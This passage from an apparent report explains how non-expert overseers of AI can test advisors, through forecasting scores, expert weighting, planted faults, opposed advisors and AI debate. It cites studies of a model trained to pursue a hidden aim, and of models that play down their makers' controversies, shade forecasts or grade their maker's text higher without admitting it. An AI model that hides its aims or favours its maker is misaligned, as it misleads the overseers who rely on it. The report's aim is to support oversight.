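The method fails for rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and one advisor says 1% while another says 0.1%, telling them apart by the same standard takes almost 2,000 forecasts. Until the first disaster, the advisor who says 0.1% has the better score, and there is a 37% chance that a century passes without one. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at 10%, roughly Paul Christiano's figure, and another puts it at 1%. After a year without a takeover,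 an overseer who had trusted them equally would favour the second by only 52 to 48.

### Cooke's method

Overseers often need a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as how many attacks a monitoring system will miss. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing a method for putting such questions to experts. The method, described in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), mixes test questions in with the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

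For every question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. Even for a good judge, the truth would fall outside the range on three or more of ten questions 7% of the time, so three misses could be bad luck. Five or more misses would happen to a good judge only 0.2% of the time. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, but it also accounts for how often the truth falls above or below the middle estimate.

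A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can usually be right by giving a range too wide to be useful, such as predicting that a model will succeed at between 1% and 99% of tasks. The method weights each expert by the product of the two scores and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff.

One study used the method to estimate what invasive species arriving by ship had cost the American side of the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 test questions about matters such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, before government agencies published the figures. The method gave weight to only two of the nine. Their combined answers scored 0.93 for accuracy on the test questions, while an equally weighted average of all nine scored 0.04. For the quantities the study set out to estimate, the two approaches gave similar middle estimates, but the equally weighted average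 had ranges about a third wider.

Such uneven results are normal. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts gave ranges too inaccurate to attribute to chance at the usual 5% level. Reputation is little help in identifying the rest. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

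Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and judged them on the rest. The performance-weighted combination beat the equally weighted one in 42 of 49 studies because it was more precise, though it was slightly less accurate on the held-back questions. Cooke has a stake in the method, but the data are public.

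Another of their comparisons may matter more to an overseer with a small budget. Averaging everyone's middle estimates typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method's, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no test questions.

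Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the full method "fairly demanding", and Cooke and colleagues think the hardest part is finding analysts who can run it. The test questions have to come from the experts' own field, because experts do no better than anyone else on general knowledge, and their scores on it predict nothing useful.

AI companies can draw plenty of suitable questions from their unpublished test results. A board could choose ten, such as how many of 500 attempts to get round a filter succeeded, and ask its advisors to estimate a range for each before they see the answers. This would not work for the staff who ran the tests, because they already know the results.

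### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions on 172 questions from 169 people, including experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity and "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI. Across four AI benchmarks, or standard tests, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

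In a later survey, 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media account, predicted what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress. Every row of the table except the first and last shows their median answers, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

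| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (asked in 2022) | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Best score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
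| Best score on hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Will OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high"? | 30% | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will anyone solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026? | Superforecasters 10% | Yes, in November |

The last row concerns a famous set of mathematical problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2027. OpenAI solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann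 hypothesis in November.

Events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. But in most of these surprises, AI progressed faster than the experts expected. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

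In August, Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the Epoch survey, reviewed ten personal forecasts for 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) estimates that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than Cotra had expected. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of expectations, though no AI had come close to planning a wedding. Several of the forecasts were hard to score. For example, it was unclear whether an AI could already organise a child's birthday party, because nobody may have tried to set one up to do it. An overseer should agree with an advisor beforehand on what will count as a forecast coming true.

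The 421 forecasters erred in both directions. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. They did best on benchmarks, where they had a trend to follow, and worse on risk ratings and revenue, the kind of consequences overseers mostly need advice about.

Advisors should also have to forecast better than a simple formula. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. An advisor who can't beat the formula isn't worth hiring for forecasts, but may still be worth hiring for other reasons.

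AI systems may offer a second cheap yardstick. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, objects that the human scores date from 2024, a limitation the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has a stake in the answer. The stronger systems include some from xAI and Google DeepMind, and an overseer of either company should use a system from a different developer.

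### Checking a single piece of advice

A track record takes months or years to build. An overseer who has one report and a decision due next week can instead plant cases whose answers are already known, split the report's claim into parts that a layperson can check, or have a second team repeat some of the tests.

The second team should work without seeing the first result, because it may otherwise stop looking for mistakes as soon as its own figure matches. Repeating every test roughly doubles the cost, but repeating a random sample is cheaper, as the repeat visits in Gujarat showed. If an evaluator misreported five of 50 tests and a second team repeated ten at random, the second team would have a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the misreported tests. AI models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the teams need to agree beforehand how large a difference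 counts as a disagreement. Repeating a test also doesn't reveal flaws in the test itself.

Planted cases test whether an evaluator can find a problem known to be there. American medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the sender knows. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not.

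Planting known faults is a practical way to estimate an evaluator's detection rate, which an overseer needs to interpret a finding of "low risk". Suppose a good evaluator finds 90% of serious faults and a poor one finds 40%. If the overseer plants ten faults and sets the pass mark at seven, the good evaluator passes about 99% of the time and the poor one about 5%. Ten cases are enough here, compared with 84 for the two forecasters, because the difference in skill is much larger. The overseer should also include some sound models, since an evaluator who calls everything dangerous would find every planted fault.

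Planting faults takes more work than repeating tests. Someone with technical skill has to build them, and the evaluator must not know which models contain them. The results cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. An evaluator with a perfect score could still miss a model whose aims are better hidden than those in the test models.

Splitting a claim into parts is the check that needs the fewest resources, mainly an assistant's time and permission to see the records. Most ministers can't check the claim "This model cannot help a gang shut down a hospital", but a minister's assistant can find out how many attempts the testers made and whether they tried with the safety filter switched off. The survey answer that Anthropic miscounted was this kind of checkable part. Splitting also shows how many things must be true for a conclusion to hold. If there are ten, each independent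 and 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

Mathematics shows how far splitting can go. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. People could therefore trust the proof without reading it, though someone who knows the subject still had to confirm that the statement being proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

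No one can yet put the claim "this model will not cause a catastrophe" in a form that a layperson can check. Safety claims can be split into parts, but these are only partly checkable, and a layperson who confirms every part on the advisor's list will not notice one that the advisor left off. It also takes an expert to judge whether the parts together support the conclusion.

### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

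The main objection to this testing is that overseers care most about questions nobody can check in time, such as whether a model would deceive its makers.

The 2022 tournament gives the objection some support. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so an overseer who picked the best scorers would still not have known which view of the long-term risk to adopt. Nobody knows the long-term answers yet, so this doesn't show whether good short-term forecasters are also better at long-term questions. With only 38 questions resolved, luck also strongly affected the ranking, which would hide any real connection.

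The best evidence that the differences between experts aren't just luck comes from a test that Cooke and colleagues ran on their 49 panels. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas luck would have produced two or three such panels. Some experts are consistently better than others at judging how much they know across questions in their field.

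An advisor's accuracy on test questions may not carry over to a different kind of question. Colson and Cooke looked at 78 studies from two collections, and the answers to the real questions were later observed in only two of those studies. The evidence that the method works therefore comes almost entirely from test questions.

A test score is more useful the more closely the test resembles the decision. A board that wants to know whether its company's monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its work learns more from planting sabotage and checking whether it is caught than from the monitoring team's forecasts of next year's benchmarks. Scores are also safer for ruling advisors out than for choosing whom to believe. If an advisor's 90% ranges miss the truth half the time on familiar material, the board has no reason to trust that advisor's confident figure on something nobody has seen before.

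## Does hearing opposed advisors help a non-expert judge?

An advisor who scores well on test questions can still give a slanted answer to the question the overseer needs answered. Courts expect this and let each side bring its own expert. An overseer could likewise hear a company's engineer and one of the company's critics together. Economists have worked out when hearing opposed advisors should help, and researchers have begun to test the idea on people who watch debates between AI models.

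### What one biased advisor can get across

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a decision-maker who relies on a better-informed advisor with slightly different aims. Suppose a regulator must choose how strict the safeguards on a new AI model should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and only the advisor knows it. The regulator's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen level and the right one. The advisor, a safety campaigner, always wants a level 0.1 above the right one.

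The regulator can't get a reliable number by asking the campaigner for it. If the regulator believed the answer, the campaigner would add 0.1. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the campaigner would add 0.2, and so on until the answer was uninformative.

The campaigner can credibly convey only whether the right level is below or above 0.3. The regulator then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the right level is 0.28, the campaigner would like 0.38, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". If the right level is 0.32, the campaigner would like 0.42, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above". To keep the campaigner honest, each range has to be 0.4 (four times the bias) wider than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore not fit on the scale.

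The regulator's expected loss is 0.031 with this vague advice, compared with 0.083 for choosing 0.5 with no advice. If the campaigner decided instead, the expected loss would be only 0.010, the square of the bias. But few regulators know an advisor's bias that precisely, and letting the advisor decide means leaving the value judgement to them too.

Communication stops once the bias reaches 0.25, because one range would then have to be wider than the other by at least the entire scale. Even if the right level were almost 0, the campaigner would want at least 0.25 and would gain by exaggerating. The regulator would hear the same plea for strictness whatever the facts, and would learn nothing from it.

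### Adding a second advisor

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two such advisors in turn. Consulting both always helps when they lean opposite ways, but is never better than consulting one when they lean the same way.

Suppose the regulator also hears from a company engineer who wants a level 0.1 too low. The regulator can ask the campaigner whether the right level is below 0.2, and the engineer whether it is above 0.8. A "yes" from either goes against that advisor's bias. The regulator picks 0.1 if only the campaigner says yes, 0.9 if only the engineer does, and 0.5 otherwise. Neither advisor can gain by lying, and the expected loss falls from 0.031 to 0.019. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can lead the advisors to reveal the right level exactly.

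Real disputes don't meet several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that both advisors know the right answer, so a second advisor can correct the first one's bias but never an honest mistake. In practice, nobody knows exactly how dangerous a frontier AI system is, so a second advisor can be worth hearing even if both have the same bias. The model also assumes that the regulator knows the direction and size of each advisor's bias. That is harder to judge for an academic who takes a company's grants and also campaigns for regulation.

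The two advisors may also be unevenly matched, since a company usually has more data than its critics and can hire better speakers. But advisors in the model can only talk, while a real overseer can demand test records. The model's least realistic assumption may be that the listener draws exactly the right conclusion from what each side says. In the coin-jar experiment, people who knew about their advisor's incentive still didn't discount the advice enough.

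### People who judged AI debates

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI models by having two of them argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than the models do. The three hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. Most later experiments compare debate with a single AI advisor that argues for an answer the researchers assign it, which is wrong half the time.

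*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked human judges about science-fiction stories that only the AI advisors could read. The advisors could show the judges quotations, which a program checked against the text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited equal numbers of judges with mainstream and sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject.

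| Experiment | Accuracy with one advisor | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, against 60% unaided | 88%, against 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60%, against 61% beforehand | 70%, against 63% beforehand |
| Carro and colleagues | 49%, against 51% beforehand | 58%, against 41% beforehand |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. The judges in the 2024 experiment did best, probably because the debaters could show them evidence the judges lacked. The 2026 result is much weaker. Debate made those judges more accurate than they had been before, but only a little better than guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart, and with roughly a hundred people in each, the nine-point gap at the end could be due to chance.

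The COVID-19 experiment shows most clearly the risk of relying on one advisor. Just 49% of the judges who began with the right answer kept it after hearing only from an advisor who argued against it. Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for a single advisor (lower is better). Both scores are poor, and the single-advisor score is worse than the score from always answering "50%".

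These comparisons overstate the benefit of debate, because few real advisors are wrong half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used weaker AI models as judges on nine kinds of question. Debate beat a single advisor on all nine, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They also tested the more realistic case where the advisor chooses which answer to defend. A lone advisor then convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, while adding an opponent made the wrong answers much less convincing.

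### When debate fails

A skilled speaker can win a debate for the wrong side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used needless jargon, padding, fallacies, or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

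The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may work less well. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody could point out the trick, as a live opponent might have. Still, an overseer could reasonably limit both sides to the same number of words and ask them to explain every technical term.

For a critic to help, it also has to know more than the judge, and the judge has to check what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and judges checked less after hearing from a critic, treating its objections as testimony. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. If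 people behave similarly, a board might get most of the benefit of debate from one written critique by a competent outsider, provided somebody checks its claims.

Carro and colleagues found that pooling judges' separate verdicts after a debate, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. A board that hears two opposed advisors could therefore have each director write down a verdict, and how sure they are of it, before the directors discuss the debate.

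### How courts and committees use rival experts

American federal judges may appoint a neutral expert in addition to hearing the experts the parties hire. In the 1990s the judge in charge of thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused the immune-system diseases at issue. Such appointments are rare. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, reported in 1993 that only about a fifth of the judges they surveyed had ever made one. When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice.

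That shows how much influence a neutral expert has, not how often the expert is right. This influence also makes the choice of expert almost as important as the verdict. In frontier AI, so many qualified people have worked for a developer or socialize with its staff that both sides might object to anyone the overseer picked.

Australian courts developed a method, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", that needs no neutral expert. The rival experts meet before the hearing and write down where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence side by side, and the judge can put the same question to each. In a 2016 review for England's Civil Justice Council, most of the judges surveyed said it improved the evidence and saved time. No one could check whether their verdicts became more accurate, because a court rarely learns the true answer afterwards.

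*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares how accurately AI judges decide after a debate and after a procedure in which two AI advisors work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate with the joint procedure, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. This hints that the joint procedure could help a director who can't follow the technical argument, since that director may be more like the weak judges. The danger is that the two advisors settle on a compromise that suits them both. A board could ask METR and the company's own safety staff to list together the points they dispute and the evidence that would change each side's mind.

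When advisors all agree, an overseer can assign someone to argue the other side. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on a single expert's recommendation. Sincere disagreement seems to work better. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups came up with more original solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. AI models may also argue less effectively for a side they don't believe, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found them more convincing when they argued for what they appeared to believe, though the judges were AI models too.

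One risk of choosing sincere opponents is that their own assumptions may go untested. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The organisers chose people who already thought the agency too complacent. Nobody tested the group's own assumptions, and many of its alarming estimates later proved too high.

### Giving a fringe view half the time

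A hearing with one expert on each side can make a 95-to-5 split among experts look like an even one. In a 2016 study, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of various questions. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling broad agreement among experts from division, even though they could see the counts.

Telling an audience about the consensus is therefore not enough to cancel the effect of giving both sides equal time. An overseer could give the minority view less time, or ask for it in writing, but a non-expert may not be able to tell which view is the fringe one. That is easier for a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, than for the chance of an AI catastrophe, where well-informed people's estimates differ more than tenfold. Where no consensus exists, giving two serious views equal time does not distort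 the audience's impression much.

### Can an overseer ask an AI model instead?

AI models answer in seconds, cost little and will argue either side on request. Legislators already use them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), both chambers of the US Congress allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House also allows Claude. Staff use chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings, and one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses. If a committee did that for a hearing on AI, it would be using a company's product to help choose who testified about that company. The House bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked knew of either chamber disciplining anyone for breaking its rules.

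Other parliaments are trying to control the practice. The European Parliament is building an official platform with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. One national assembly described by the IPU, the international association of parliaments, requires staff to check all AI-assisted work and to tell members when they have used AI.

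Among regulators, the FDA has described its use of AI in the most detail. Its staff use an assistant called Elsa to speed up reviews of trial plans and scientific evaluations and to choose which factories to inspect. Early versions sometimes invented studies. The agency now checks AI output against its own data, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). In early 2026, the FDA abruptly moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini (Chew and Yang, *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, 2026). Reviewers could learn little about the assistant's reliability with the new model from any record of its reliability with the old one.

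There is no public evidence that an overseer has relied on a model to judge its own maker's safety claims. An overseer who did would be relying on a single advisor with a possible conflict of interest. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 damaging news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies compared with those of other companies. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

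The bias can also affect forecasts. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models gave a lower chance of an AI investment bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias on that question, and many of the effects in the study were small. In another test, Anthropic's coding agent gave higher marks to text labelled as Claude's than to similar text labelled as a rival's. Telling the agent to grade fairly removed that bias, but the same instruction did not work on OpenAI's agent. An overseer could remove company names from a document before asking a model to review it, although the model might still recognise the company from the details.

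Using a rival company's model addresses bias toward one maker, but not bias toward interests that the whole industry shares. The rival's model may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

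AI models from different companies also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions. Averaging three forecasters with errors that similar reduces the error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The correlation partly reflects events that would have surprised any forecaster, so it overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Even so, a minister who gets the same answer from three chatbots has much less evidence than three independent advisors would provide. Combining models also added little when they graded answers in *SLMJury* (2026), where the best panel of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

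In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58% to 64% when the panels mixed different models, but did not help when the judges were copies of one model. This gain is too small to justify letting a mixed panel decide whether a model is safe.

A safer use is to ask several models for objections to a company's risk report, and to have them give the page each objection concerns and the record that would settle it. The minister's staff can then put the objections to the company and discard any that turn out to be invented. A model biased towards its maker may leave out the worst problem, so a human critic with access to the evidence should still draw up a separate list.
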